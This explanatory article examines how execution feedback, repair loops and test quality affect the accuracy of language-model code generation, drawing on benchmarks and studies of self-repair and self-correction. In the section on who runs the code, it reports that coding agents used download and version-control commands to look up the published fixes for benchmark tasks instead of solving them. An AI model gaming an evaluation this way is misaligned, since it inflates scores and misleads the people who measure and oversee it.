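# How much code generation accuracy depends on running the code and reading the result

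## What it means for a model to run code and read the result

Code generation is the use of a large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude, to write computer programs from a description in ordinary language. The model writes the program as text, piece by piece, without running it. Early products left the testing to the programmer. GitHub Copilot, for example, which was released as a preview in June 2021 (Michels, Abu Ghazaleh and colleagues, *Vibe Coding*, 2026), only suggested lines of code in the programmer's editor. Many tools that appeared in 2024 and 2025 also run the code, return any errors to the model and let it try again, sometimes many times before a person looks at the result. Running the code generally makes the final program more accurate, though the size of the gain depends heavily on what researchers compare it with.

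In single-shot generation, the model writes one program and nobody runs any code before it is submitted. Execution feedback is the information returned by compiling or running code, including pass or fail results, error messages, failing inputs, printed values, and timings. A repair loop runs the program, gives the model its failed code and the feedback, prompts it for a corrected version, and repeats.

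### A function that fails on one input

Suppose someone asks for a Python function that returns the median of a list of numbers, the middle value once the list is in order. A list of even length has no single middle value, so the convention is to take the mean of the two values nearest the middle. A model might write this:

```python
def median(values):
    ordered = sorted(values)
    return ordered[len(ordered) // 2]
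```

The function correctly returns 2 for the list 3, 1, 2, but it returns 3 instead of 2.5 for the list 4, 1, 3, 2. Under single-shot generation, the user receives the function with this bug. It looks fine and never crashes on a non-empty list of numbers, but it gives wrong answers on most lists of even length.

A repair loop would first run a unit test, a short piece of code that checks one isolated part of a program, usually by comparing its output on a known input with the expected answer:

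```python
def test_median():
    assert median([3, 1, 2]) == 2
    assert median([4, 1, 3, 2]) == 2.5
```

The first check passes and the second fails. Pytest, a common testing tool for Python, prints roughly this:

```
>       assert median([4, 1, 3, 2]) == 2.5
E       assert 3 == 2.5
E        +  where 3 = median([4, 1, 3, 2])
```

The loop now sends the model the original request, the failed function and this output. The model returns a corrected version, which passes both checks, and the loop stops:

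```python
def median(values):
    ordered = sorted(values)
    middle = len(ordered) // 2
    if len(ordered) % 2 == 1:
        return ordered[middle]
    return (ordered[middle - 1] + ordered[middle]) / 2
```

Published loops work in much the same way. In *How Many Tries Does It Take?*, Arimbur (2026) allowed up to five attempts per problem and wrote each retry as *c*ᵢ = *M*(*p*, *c*ᵢ₋₁, *e*ᵢ₋₁). The model *M* receives the problem *p*, its previous code and the error from that code, and returns new code. The prompt omits any earlier attempts. In *Teaching Large Language Models to Self-Debug*, Chen, Lin and colleagues (2023) had the model explain its program line by line before correcting it, as programmers do in rubber duck debugging.

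### Verdict, diagnosis and observation

The test run on the median function returned several kinds of information, which are worth distinguishing because an experiment or a product can supply one without the others.

The verdict is whether the program passed or failed. It determines when the loop stops and which program the loop keeps, even if the model never receives it. In blind resampling, for example, the loop responds to a failed test by sending the original prompt again, with no information about the failure. If the first attempt at a median function fails on even-length lists, some later attempts will handle them, and the loop keeps the first one that passes. So a loop can raise accuracy a good deal without the model using an error message, and an experiment meant to show that the message helps has to rule this out.

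The diagnosis is the information about which input failed and how. Here it is the list 4, 1, 3, 2, the returned value 3 and the expected value 2.5, which suggest fairly directly that the function returned the upper of the two middle values instead of their average. How much diagnosis the model gets depends on the set-up and the error. In the self-debugging experiments, Chen and colleagues distinguished "simple feedback", a statement that the program is wrong and a request to fix it, from unit-test feedback, which adds the runtime errors and the results of the failed tests. A misspelt variable name produces an error message containing the name, whereas the median function produces an AssertionError in Python. The code ran to the end but returned the wrong answer, so the model still has to work out why.

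A careful reader could get the verdict and the diagnosis for this function without a computer, by tracing four numbers through three lines. Austin, Odena and colleagues (2021) found in *Program Synthesis with Large Language Models* that even their largest models, with 137 billion parameters, generally could not predict a program's output on a given input, and that training them on the task did not fix this. But a current model would trace the median function easily. So on short, self-contained code, a strong enough model could work out for itself some of the information that a run supplies.

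An observation, by contrast, is a fact about the library, the data or the machine that the source code does not show. If the numbers come from a spreadsheet and one cell contains the text "n/a", the corrected function now stops at the sorting step with an error saying that Python cannot compare text with a number. Rereading the request and the function would not have revealed this, because neither mentioned text. Scale Labs' *SWE Atlas*, a benchmark suite for coding agents, contains whole questions of this type. In one, the agent has to start a mail server whose destination never answers and observe how long each connection attempt takes to time out and which log entries mark the retries.

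### Public and hidden tests

A wrong program can pass a weak test. If the test for the median function had contained only the list 3, 1, 2, the faulty version would have passed and the loop would have stopped. If it had contained only the list 4, 1, 3, 2, a function that always returned 2.5 would have passed. Researchers therefore separate public tests, which the model or its loop may use, from hidden tests, which they reserve for scoring.

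Studies differ in how many of a benchmark's tests they use while the model is revising its code. On a benchmark with three tests per problem, Chen and colleagues put one test in the self-debugging prompt and hid the other two, so a program that passed the visible test might still be wrong. Arimbur ran the benchmark's test cases inside the loop and counted a problem as solved when they passed. That loop had a perfect signal for when to stop, which someone using a coding tool at work seldom has.

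Hidden tests can also miss bugs. Liu, Xia and colleagues (2023), in *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?*, show a ChatGPT program that should return the sorted common elements of two lists. It sorts the elements but then returns them as a set, which does not preserve order. The program still passed the benchmark's own tests.

### Pass@1, pass@k and resolve rate

The usual score for small programming problems is pass@1, the share of problems that one sampled program solves, where solving means passing all the scoring tests. Pass@k is the share that at least one of *k* sampled programs solves. Counting this directly gives noisy figures, so Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, the OpenAI paper on the Codex model, sampled a larger number *n* of programs per problem, counted the number *c* that passed, and averaged this quantity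 over the problems:

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \binom{n-c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}$$

The fraction is the chance that *k* programs drawn at random from the *n* are all incorrect. If three of ten programs pass, pass@1 is 0.30 and pass@5 is about 0.92. Codex solved 28.8% of the problems with one sample per problem and 70.2% with 100.

Pass@k can mislead because, as Chen and colleagues point out in the Codex paper, it amounts to letting an oracle that already knows the tests pick the best of the *k* programs. An autocomplete tool can't choose this way, since it has no tests for the code it is about to suggest and has to show the user one completion. Pass@1 can also mislead, because papers on repair often use the name for the score of the final program after several tries.

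The standard measure for work on whole software projects is the resolve rate, which is the share of real issues (bug reports and feature requests) for which the submitted patch passes the official tests. Scale Labs' *SWE-Bench Pro* gives the two conditions for passing. Tests that failed before the change must now pass, and tests that passed before must still pass, so a fix that breaks something else does not count.

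### The benchmarks

HumanEval, from the Codex paper, has 164 hand-written Python problems, with an average of 7.7 tests each. Each problem gives the model a function's name, its inputs and a short description. MBPP (Mostly Basic Programming Problems), by Austin and colleagues, has 974 entry-level Python tasks with three tests each. The team checked and edited 426 of the tasks by hand.

Liu and colleagues built EvalPlus because existing benchmarks had too few tests per problem. It starts from test inputs that ChatGPT proposes, mutates them into many more, and compares each program's output with that of a reference solution. HumanEval+ has an average of 764 tests per problem, compared with fewer than ten in the original HumanEval. Scores on it fell by as much as 19% to 29%, depending on *k*. MBPP+ adds tests to MBPP in the same way.

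*Measuring Coding Challenge Competence With APPS* (Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues, 2021) describes APPS, a set of 10,000 introductory, interview and competition problems collected from programming sites. Problems in the test half have 21.2 tests on average, but some have only two. The team checked 12 programs that had passed both tests on such problems and found that 8 were wrong.

LiveCodeBench takes its problems from programming contests and records the date of each, so researchers can score a model only on problems published after its training data ends. *LiveCodeBench* (Jain, Han and colleagues, 2024) describes a set of 511 problems with about 17 tests each. The benchmark also scores how well a model repairs its code. After a failure, the model receives the error message or a failing test and submits a second program.

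SWE-bench tests models on real projects rather than single functions. Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *SWE-bench*, gathered 2,294 issues from 12 Python projects on GitHub, which average 438,000 lines of code. They also made SWE-bench Lite, a subset of 300 more self-contained issues. For SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI (2024), in *Introducing SWE-bench Verified*, selected 500 issues after 93 software developers had screened a sample for vague descriptions and unfair tests. The agent does not see the scoring tests in any version.

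Michels and colleagues describe the early benchmarks as saturated, and Arimbur concedes that HumanEval and MBPP were already relatively easy by 2025 standards. If a model solves 95% of problems at the first attempt, running the code and repairing it can add at most five percentage points, however useful the feedback is. The 511 LiveCodeBench problems all date from May 2024 or earlier, so they may well be in a current model's training data.

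SWE-bench Verified also looks solved. The best model in 2023 resolved 1.96% of the original SWE-bench, while Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 scores 95.5% on Verified, according to a table that R&D World (2026) compiled from company documents in June. The 2023 model received the issue and some files found by keyword search, and wrote its patch without running anything. Better models, an easier set of issues and the ability to run code all contribute to the difference, so it doesn't measure the value of execution alone.

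There is also reason to doubt the newer figure of 95.5%. In *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities*, OpenAI (2026) audited 138 of the 500 problems and found that 59.4%, or about 82, had flaws in their tests or descriptions that made them extremely difficult or impossible to solve fairly. That score allows only 22 or 23 failures, so the model must have passed at least about 60 of the 82. It probably relied at least partly on memory, since every leading model that OpenAI probed could reproduce some of the original fixes or problem texts. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark and recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead, but later estimated in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* that about 30% of that benchmark's tasks were also broken.

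### Who runs the code

A suggestion-only assistant, such as Copilot's original autocompletion, proposes code but cannot run anything. The user may run the suggestion, but the model never receives the result.

With a human relay, a person runs the model's code and passes back the errors or results, usually by pasting them into a chat. The model can receive a verdict, a diagnosis and even observations, but only those the person thinks to collect and copy. Each round also takes that person's time.

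A coding agent is a model in a loop that can read files, edit them and run commands itself. Michels and colleagues list Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex CLI among the examples. An agent gets its feedback faster and can choose what to run. For example, it can print the contents of the spreadsheet column before writing the median function. The same model can be used in all three arrangements, with different permissions.

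Those permissions carry risks, which is why it matters how much execution improves accuracy. Running code can delete files, send data elsewhere or alter a live database, whereas suggested code has no effect until someone acts on it. Faulty programs can do this damage as well as malicious ones. The Codex team treated generated programs as a security risk from the start and ran them in a sandbox, an isolated environment whose firewall blocked all network connections except those the experiment needed.

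An agent that is allowed to run tests can usually run other commands too. Scale Labs reported in July 2026 that agents using recent models had begun using ordinary download and version-control commands to look up the published fixes for its test-writing tasks, and it had to change the dataset to stop them. Such lookups can inflate the measured benefit of execution, because a benchmark score does not show whether the agent reached its answer by testing or looked it up.

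Someone who decides what an assistant may do, such as in a hospital or a bank, can forbid it to run code, require code to go through a person first, or allow it to run code only in a sandbox. A sandbox without network access or real data still provides verdicts and diagnoses for code like the median function, but it would not have revealed the "n/a" in the spreadsheet. Each restriction lowers the risk of side effects and may reduce accuracy, so it is hard to choose sensibly without an estimate of how much accuracy might be lost.

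## How much a test result can add in principle

Part of the gain from running code follows from probability alone. Suppose a model solves a certain problem with probability *p* on each attempt, the attempts are independent, and a perfect test passes every correct program and fails every wrong one. The chance that *k* attempts all fail is (1 − *p*) multiplied by itself *k* times, so a loop that keeps the first passing program ends with a correct one with probability

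$$1-(1-p)^k$$

If *p* is 0.4, at least one of five attempts succeeds with probability 1 − 0.6⁵, or 0.92. Without a way to check the programs, the extra attempts don't help, because a random pick from the five is still correct with probability 0.4. The pass-or-fail verdict alone therefore raises accuracy from 0.40 to 0.92, even if the model never receives an error message. Most of this gain comes early, with the second attempt adding 0.24 and the fifth only about 0.05. Since the loop stops at the first pass, it uses 2.3 attempts on average.

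### Problems of unequal difficulty

The figure of 0.92 assumes that every problem is equally hard. Suppose instead that *p* is 0.8 on half the problems and 0 on the other half. The average is still 0.4, so pass@1 looks the same, but five attempts solve nearly all of the first half and none of the second, about 0.50 in total. The correct calculation averages over the problems after applying the formula, as *More Bang for the Buck* (2026) sets out:

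$$\text{pass@}k = 1-\mathbb{E}\left[(1-p)^k\right]$$

Using the average *p* in the simple formula instead never gives too low a figure and usually gives one that is too high. The error can be large. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) reports that Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model, solves 128 maths problems at an average rate of 27%. If the problems were equally hard, ten attempts at each would solve 96% of them. The model's actual rates on the individual problems give 61%, because it almost never solves 44 of them. Switching to another model gives limited help because models tend to fail on the same problems. In Iyengar's data, all 175 systems failed on the same 26 of the 500 issues in SWE-bench Verified, although some of those 26 may be among the issues with faulty tests.

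Further attempts also help less when some problems are very hard. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) shows that when enough problems have success rates near zero, the share left unsolved after *k* attempts shrinks only as a power law, roughly *k* to the power −α. Halving that share then takes 2 to the power 1/α times as many attempts (*When More Sampling Hurts*, 2026), or four times as many if α is 0.5. More attempts never solve a problem whose success rate *p* is exactly zero.

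### Repair against a fresh attempt

A repair loop also gives the model its failed program and the diagnosis. If a single attempt succeeds with probability *p* and a repair after a failure succeeds with probability *r*, one attempt followed by one repair succeeds with probability *p* + (1 − *p*)*r*. With *p* at 0.4 and *r* at 0.5, that is 0.70. Two independent attempts give 0.64, so the diagnosis adds 0.06, and the other 0.24 of the improvement over a single attempt requires only the verdict. With *r* at 0.3, the total is 0.58, which is worse than discarding the failed program and starting again.

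So repair is worthwhile only if *r* exceeds the chance that a fresh attempt solves *that same problem*. This chance can be far below the average *p*, because a failure is evidence that the problem is hard. In the example where half the problems are impossible, only one failure in six comes from the easier half, so a fresh attempt after a failure succeeds with probability of about 0.13. A repair rate of 0.3 would give a total success rate of 0.58, compared with 0.48 for a fresh attempt. But to reach that repair rate, the model would have to repair some programs for problems it never solves from scratch.

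An error message could make this possible, for instance by revealing a misunderstanding that the model repeats on every attempt. But Olausson, Inala and colleagues (2023), in *Is Self-Repair a Silver Bullet for Code Generation?*, found that repair and generation success rates rise and fall together. Programs for easier problems are easier to repair, but those problems are also easier to solve from scratch. The formula doesn't determine which rate is higher, so finding out requires experiments that give both methods the same number of attempts.

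### Choosing which program to repair

After several failures, the loop can repair any of its failed programs, including earlier repairs, or start again. Tang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Code Repair with LLMs gives an Exploration-Exploitation Tradeoff*, treat this choice as a bandit problem, in which a gambler faces slot machines with unknown odds and must divide plays between the machine that looks best and those barely tried. Each program is a machine, and repairing it is a play that wins if the new program passes every test. If the new program fails, it becomes another machine.

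Their algorithm, REx, uses Thompson sampling. For each program it keeps a probability distribution over the chance that a repair would work, draws one random value from each distribution, and repairs the program with the highest draw. If a program passes a fraction *h* of the tests and *N* repairs of it have failed, the distribution is

$$\text{Beta}\big(1+Ch,\; 1+C(1-h)+N\big)$$

where *C* sets how much weight the test results get. The mean is (1 + *Ch*)/(2 + *C* + *N*). With *C* at 10, a program that passes 80% of the tests starts at 0.75, and one that passes 60% starts at 0.58. After four failed repairs the first program has dropped to 0.56, so REx will now tend to try the second. These values are optimistic by design and serve only to rank the options. A fresh attempt counts as a repair of the empty program, which starts at 0.5 and also drops with each failure. Resampling and repair thus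 compete within one procedure.

Tang and colleagues compared REx with simpler policies, such as always repairing the program that passes the most tests. With GPT-4, REx needed about half as many model calls as the best competing method on the competition problems in APPS, and between a half and a fifth as many on a software verification task. It saved no calls on the introductory APPS problems. With budgets of up to 300 calls per problem, REx usually solved only modestly more problems, so a better search policy mainly reduces the number of calls needed.

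REx relies on the share of tests passed, which can mislead because a program with entirely the wrong approach may pass most of the tests, while a nearly correct one may crash on all of them. CodeTriage, the method in *Make Every Expansion Count* (2026), instead learns to judge a proposed repair from its content. *A Theoretical Analysis of Test-Driven Code Generation* (2026) argues from indirect evidence that an ordinary repair loop already approximates Thompson sampling, because models train on project histories in which failed attempts precede a working fix.

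### When wrong programs pass the test

All of these calculations assume a perfect test. Suppose now that a wrong program passes with probability 0.2, while a correct one still always passes. With *p* at 0.4, an attempt passes with probability 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.52, and a passing program is correct with probability 0.4/0.52, or about 0.77. More attempts make it likelier that something passes, but they don't make a passing program any likelier to be correct. Iyengar gives the general formula for the chance of ending with a correct program:

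$$S_k=\frac{a}{s}\left(1-(1-s)^k\right)$$

Here *a* is the chance that an attempt is both correct and accepted (0.4 in the example), and *s* is the chance that it is accepted, whether or not it is correct (0.52). Five attempts now give an accuracy of 0.75 instead of 0.92, and no number of attempts gives more than 0.77. In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) call the difference between this maximum and single-attempt accuracy the verifier gain, which is 0.37 here.

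A faulty test does more harm when problems differ in difficulty. The table compares the same faulty test on problems that all have *p* = 0.4 and on a mixture where half have *p* = 0.8 and half have *p* = 0. In the remaining cases, no program passes the test.

| Attempts | Equal difficulty: correct program | Equal difficulty: wrong program accepted | Mixture: correct program | Mixture: wrong program accepted |
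|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.12 | 0.40 | 0.12 |
| 2 | 0.59 | 0.18 | 0.46 | 0.20 |
| 5 | 0.75 | 0.22 | 0.48 | 0.36 |
| 10 | 0.77 | 0.23 | 0.48 | 0.47 |

In the mixture, the loop soon solves the easier problems and spends its later attempts on impossible ones, where only a wrong program can pass. By the tenth attempt, about half of the accepted programs are wrong.

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, found this pattern in real data. They used the original HumanEval and MBPP tests to accept programs, and the much larger EvalPlus test sets to check whether the accepted programs were correct. Several weaker models could not have matched GPT-4o's single-attempt accuracy even with unlimited attempts, because too many of the programs that passed the original tests were wrong.

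They also calculated how many attempts are worth making if accepting a correct program earns one point and accepting a wrong one loses some number of points. With a four-point penalty, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four models in that comparison, even though making more attempts carried no penalty. With a large enough penalty, the best number was zero. The limit comes largely from a subset of problems with poor tests, so better tests would raise it.

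Iyengar's later analysis and Stroebl and colleagues' paper define the rate of false positives differently, which explains why they seem to disagree about which models are worse affected. Iyengar measures how often a wrong program passes, whereas Stroebl and colleagues measure what share of passing programs are wrong. On HumanEval, Iyengar's rate rises from 1.5% for Vicuna-7B, a weak model, to 31% for GPT-4o. A strong model's rare mistakes are probably subtler and more likely to pass, but they make up a small share of its passing programs. If, for illustration, the weak model solved 5% of problems and the strong one 87%, then at Iyengar's rates about 22% of the weak model's passing programs would be wrong, compared with 4% of the strong model's.

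Iyengar also shows that a faulty test lowers accuracy only slightly when the model makes few attempts. With two attempts in the equal-difficulty example, accuracy falls from 0.64 to 0.59. The ceiling matters most to someone who hopes to make up for a weak model with hundreds of attempts.

Tests can also reject correct programs, and tests that a model writes for itself sometimes do. The model can usually recover from this if it has attempts left, but not if it has only one. In Iyengar's data on repository agents, filtering one patch per issue through an AI judge lowered the resolve rate from 32.5% to 25.1%, because the judge rejected correct patches and the agent had no second attempt.

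### Models that check their own work

If a model could reliably find its own mistakes by rereading, it could get much of this benefit without permission to run code. In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked why a model that could do this wouldn't give the correct answer in the first place. They had models review and revise their answers to reasoning questions. In one condition, they used the known correct answers to stop the revisions as soon as the model was right.

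Using the correct answers to decide whether a model should keep its answer raised accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, from 75.9% to 84.3% for GPT-3.5 and from 95.5% to 97.5% for GPT-4. Without those answers, two rounds of self-review lowered accuracy to 74.7% for GPT-3.5 and 89.0% for GPT-4. Two earlier studies that reported gains from self-correction, on the methods RCI and Reflexion, had also used the correct answers in this way. Huang and colleagues attributed the gains reported for another method, Self-Refine, to a first prompt that described the task less fully than the review prompt did.

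A formula from Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, explains how review can do harm:

$$\text{change in accuracy} = (1-A)\times\text{recovery rate} - A\times\text{harm rate}$$

*A* is the accuracy before review, the recovery rate is the share of wrong answers that review corrects, and the harm rate is the share of correct answers that it makes wrong. Suppose the recovery rate is 0.3 and the harm rate is 0.1. A model that starts at an accuracy of 0.4 gains 0.14, but one that starts at 0.9 loses 0.06, because it has many more correct answers that review can make wrong. A perfect test eliminates the loss from correct answers made wrong, since the loop never revises a program that has passed. The gain is then (1 − *p*)*r*, as in the repair calculation.

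Huang and colleagues tested models from 2023, and results for newer models are more mixed. Zhang tested 29 open models on three sets of questions, and review lowered accuracy in 39 of 82 combinations of model and task. *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest gains on tasks whose answers are easy to check. On logic puzzles where the model can check a solution by substituting it into a formula, review raised Mistral Large's accuracy from 35% to 65% and Gemini 3 Pro's from 97% to 100%. On a difficult exam, it raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's only from 34.2% to 35.4%. The study did not include code. Tracing a short function on a given input resembles checking a logic puzzle solution, but the model still has to think of an input that exposes the bug.

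Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, do much of this checking during the first attempt. Lu and colleagues searched models' answers for phrases such as "let me check" and found them in 96% of Qwen3's outputs and 73% of DeepSeek's, but in only 1% to 2% of those from the older Llama 3 and Qwen2.5. A separate round of self-checking added almost nothing for the reasoning models. Strong models were also more likely to accept a wrong answer if they had written it themselves. *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) similarly found that models often leave errors in their own output that they would correct in someone else's.

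Training can narrow the gap further. *ReflexiCoder* (2026) describes a model trained with reinforcement learning to review and correct its code without running it. In *Self-Execution Simulation Improves Coding Models*, Maimon, Yoran and colleagues (2026) trained a Meta coding model to predict, step by step, what its own programs would print. They gave it the public tests, let it compare its predictions with the expected outputs, and allowed up to nine revisions.

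On 282 contest problems, a version trained only to write solutions scored 60.8%. A version also trained to predict program outputs scored 63.2% with its own predictions as feedback and 65.3% with real execution. Simulation therefore gave about half the gain of real execution, though this comparison is rough because the two versions were trained differently. Two models without the output-prediction training lost accuracy under the same procedure, and Qwen3-32B fell by 10.6 points. Maimon and colleagues tested only single-file programs, and they name heavy calculation, such as multiplying large numbers, as the main weakness of simulated execution.

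## Experiments that compare one attempt with a repair loop

Many studies score a model's first program, run a repair loop on the failures, and then score the final program. They almost always find a gain, often of 10 to 30 percentage points. But the loop also gives the model more tries, a pass or fail result after each one, and usually information about what went wrong. The tests sometimes reveal details of the task that the prompt left out.

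### Self-debugging

Chen and colleagues used this design in their 2023 work on self-debugging. Each turn has up to three steps: the model writes a program, explains it, and receives a message about whether it is correct. Unit tests determine correctness where the task has them; otherwise the model judges its own program. The loop ends when the program is judged correct or after ten turns, although most successful repairs took no more than three. A few worked examples in the prompt showed the models the procedure, with no training for it.

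The table shows the percentage of problems solved on MBPP and on TransCoder, where the task is to translate C++ functions into Python. The "no tests run" column gives the best result from three prompts that had the model judge and revise its own code.

| Task and model | First program | No tests run | Verdict only | Verdict and test results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TransCoder, Codex | 80.4 | 83.9 | 89.3 | 91.6 |
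| TransCoder, GPT-3.5 | 89.1 | 89.1 | 91.6 | 92.7 |
| TransCoder, GPT-4 | 77.3 | 78.4 | 80.9 | 88.8 |
| MBPP, Codex | 61.4 | 66.2 | 68.2 | 69.4 |
| MBPP, GPT-3.5 | 67.6 | 69.2 | 70.8 | 72.2 |
| MBPP, GPT-4 | 72.8 | 76.4 | 78.8 | 80.6 |

When the model also explained its code, the largest gains on TransCoder reached 12 or 13 points. The model also wrote the fourth kind of feedback, an "execution trace" that described line by line what the program would do, without access to the real intermediate values. The trace helped in some cases and hurt in others.

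With the verdict-only prompt, the model sees its failed program and learns only that it was wrong. On MBPP, this prompt improved GPT-4's accuracy by 6.0 points, compared with 7.8 for full test results, and Codex did similarly well with it on both MBPP and TransCoder. GPT-4 benefited less on TransCoder, where the prompt added only 3.6 points, compared with 11.5 for full test results. In a breakdown of GPT-3.5's successful repairs on TransCoder, more than 30% dealt with differences between C++ and Python. For example, C++ discards the fraction when it divides two integers, while Python's ordinary division keeps it. A failed test makes such differences much easier to notice.

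Spider, a set of questions to turn into database queries, has no unit tests. The loop ran each query and showed the model the first rows of the result, and the model had to decide whether they answered the question. Codex's accuracy rose from 81.3% to 84.1% overall and by 9 points on the hardest questions. The other three models gained about one point at most, so the 2% to 3% improvement usually quoted for Spider applies only to Codex.

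### Repair curves for newer models

Arimbur repeated the experiment in 2026 with seven models from Meta, Alibaba and Google, on HumanEval and on 257 problems from the hand-checked part of MBPP. The table shows the percentage solved at the first attempt, after two repair rounds, and after all four.

| Model | HumanEval: first | Two repairs | Four repairs | MBPP: first | Two repairs | Four repairs |
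|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 67.1 | 75.6 | 76.8 | 55.6 | 69.6 | 71.6 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 82.9 | 90.9 | 93.3 | 67.7 | 89.5 | 90.7 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 75.6 | 87.2 | 89.6 | 65.4 | 80.5 | 83.3 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 87.2 | 92.7 | 93.9 | 72.0 | 88.7 | 92.6 |
| Qwen3 32B | 87.8 | 92.1 | 92.7 | 70.8 | 85.6 | 88.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.6 | 95.7 | 96.3 | 63.8 | 91.8 | 93.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 73.2 | 86.6 | 90.2 | 66.5 | 89.1 | 92.2 |

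The total gain ranges from 4.9 to 17.1 points on HumanEval and from 16.0 to 30.0 on MBPP. Arimbur concludes that repair now helps every model, even at 8 billion parameters, whereas earlier work had found that it could harm weak ones. But this design could not have detected harm, because the loop stops once the code passes, so the score can only rise or stay level. The size of the gain is more informative. On HumanEval, Gemini 2.5 Flash eventually repaired 73% of its failures and Llama 3.1 8B only 30%.

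Gemini 2.5 Pro had the largest gain on HumanEval, 17.1 points, but this is partly an artefact of how the code was extracted. The model mixed its reasoning into its answers, and Arimbur's script sometimes failed to extract the code. If the next answer had a cleaner format, the problem counted as repaired, even though the original program may have been correct. This would also help explain why Pro's first score was 13 points below Flash's, Google's smaller and cheaper model.

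Two repair rounds produced between 76% and 95% of the total gain. Other studies found similar results. *The Debugging Decay Index* (2025) cites LDB, a debugger whose attempts 6 to 20 on HumanEval together added only 2.4%. These results are a good reason to limit a loop to two or three repairs and then try something else.

When most of the improvement comes from the first few retries, that is weak evidence that models learn from the error messages, because retrying without them would produce a similar curve. If a model solves a problem with probability 0.4 on each independent attempt, two retries give 74% of the improvement over the first attempt that four would give. With a probability of 0.8, they give 96%.

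Arimbur also varied the repair prompt. Llama 3.3 70B's score rose 12.2 points in two rounds when the prompt asked it to work out what the error meant, what caused it and how to fix it, compared with 6.7 points when the prompt only presented the error. Some of the difference may be noise, because the model's score before any repair varied between 81.1% and 84.1% across these runs, even though Arimbur had turned off random sampling.

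### Errors that the loop repairs

How often a repair succeeds depends on what the error message contains. In Arimbur's HumanEval runs, the models repaired about 77% of name errors, where the code refers to something undefined, and 66% of syntax errors. Assertion errors, where the program runs but returns a wrong answer, were the most common failures, and the models repaired only about 45% of them. On MBPP, whose problems are shorter, the models repaired about 63% of assertion errors.

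*Feedback Over Form* (McAndrews, 2026) tested models small enough to run on a laptop. Llama 3.2 3B solved an average of 76.6 of the 164 HumanEval problems with one attempt and 94.0 with up to three repairs. On 427 MBPP problems, its average rose from 255.8 to 286.2. Across the set-ups tested, the repair step fixed 50% to 67% of name errors on HumanEval but only 4% to 24% of assertion errors. Name errors are easier to fix because the error message contains the undefined name.

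Even an explicit error message doesn't always help a model this small. Seven of the HumanEval problems went unsolved in every set-up, and for two of these the code failed with name errors. The models used the same nonexistent identifier in every run, although the message identified it as undefined.

McAndrews also replaced the model that wrote the first draft with Qwen2.5 1.5B, keeping Llama 3.2 3B for repairs. The loop solved 93.6 problems, practically the same as before. McAndrews infers that the repairing model's ability matters more than the drafting model's. That may be right, but the comparison kept the repairing model fixed, and the two models' drafts differed little in accuracy. In one run, Qwen's drafts solved 69 problems and Llama's 76. Using a better model made far more difference than either change. Qwen2.5-Coder 3B, the same size as the Llama model but specialised for code, solved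 133.6 problems at the first attempt, and the loop added only 6.0.

Programs that run too slowly are harder to repair than programs that give wrong answers. In *Unlocking LLM Code Correction with Iterative Feedback Loops*, Zhang and Kothari (2026) gave four models up to ten attempts at difficult problems from LeetCode, a programming practice site. The next program passed more tests about 35% of the time after a wrong answer, but only about 20% of the time after a program exceeded the time limit. After a timeout, the model receives a request for a faster algorithm, with no clue to what that might be. On one problem, all ten of DeepSeek-R1's programs exceeded the time limit, and nine passed the same share of the tests.

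### Damage to working code

A repair loop also needs the pass/fail result so that it can leave correct programs alone. McAndrews removed the rule that stops the loop once a program passes, so the model revised every program, even those that already worked. Llama 3.2 3B then broke 33 of its 76 correct programs, and the three rounds resulted in net losses of 7, 9 and 13 problems. Even Qwen2.5-Coder broke 19 of its 132 correct programs.

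Some of this damage comes from rewriting more code than necessary, which ordinary test scores don't measure. *Precise Debugging Benchmark* (2026) measures it by having language models insert bugs into correct programs, so the necessary edits are known in advance. Recall is the share of the bugs that the model being tested fixes. Precision is roughly the share of its changed lines that were needed. If a program has two one-line bugs and the model fixes both by changing eight lines, recall is 100% and precision is 25%.

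The benchmark compares three conditions on 500 programs. In the first, the model gets one attempt. In the second, it gets up to three revisions and has access to its earlier failures, but not to error messages. In the third, it gets three attempts and also receives the tests and the errors. Both kinds of repeated attempt raised test scores and recall. Neither raised precision, which was often lower in the third condition than in the second. Claude Code had the highest precision of the systems that received feedback, at only about 50%.

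These models had instructions to change as little as possible. When they could edit freely, precision fell much further. In a manual check of patches that passed the tests but changed too much, two-thirds of the edits altered code that was already correct. Among patches that failed despite some correct edits, 39% had fixed every inserted bug but introduced a new one.

More recent models do better, though unevenly. On a harder set with longer bugs, GPT-5.5 passed the tests on 84.3% of programs with 60.9% precision, while Claude Opus 4.7 passed on 75.8% with 77.8% precision. GPT-5.5 would rank higher in a loop that only counts passing tests, but someone who has to review the changes in a large codebase might prefer Claude Opus 4.7 for its higher precision.

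### Extra attempts and revealing tests

All these comparisons give the loop more attempts than the baseline. Extra attempts help even without diagnosis, so the measured gain is an upper estimate of what the messages contribute. In Arimbur's own check on HumanEval, five independent samples scored within four points of the repair loop for all four models tested.

The tests can also supply details missing from the request. For example, a user might ask for "the middle value" of a list when the tests require the lower of the two middle values for lists of even length. The model can't learn this from the request, but it can from an error message that includes the failing input and the expected answer. The second program is then better because the model knows more about what the user wants, and including an example in the original prompt might have worked just as well.

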